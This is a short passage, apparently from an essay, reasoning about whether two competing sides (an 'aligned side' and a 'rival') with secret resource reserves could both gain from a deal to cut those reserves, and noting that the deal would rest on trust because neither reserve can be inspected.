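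If the contest isn't zero-sum, both sides could gain from a deal. If the aligned side cut its reserve from 8% to 3% and the rival cut its own from 5% to nothing, their relative sizes would change just as before, but after 44 doublings each would be 4.6 times as rich as it would have been without the deal. Each side would have to trust the other to make its cut, because neither could inspect a reserve whose location is secret.
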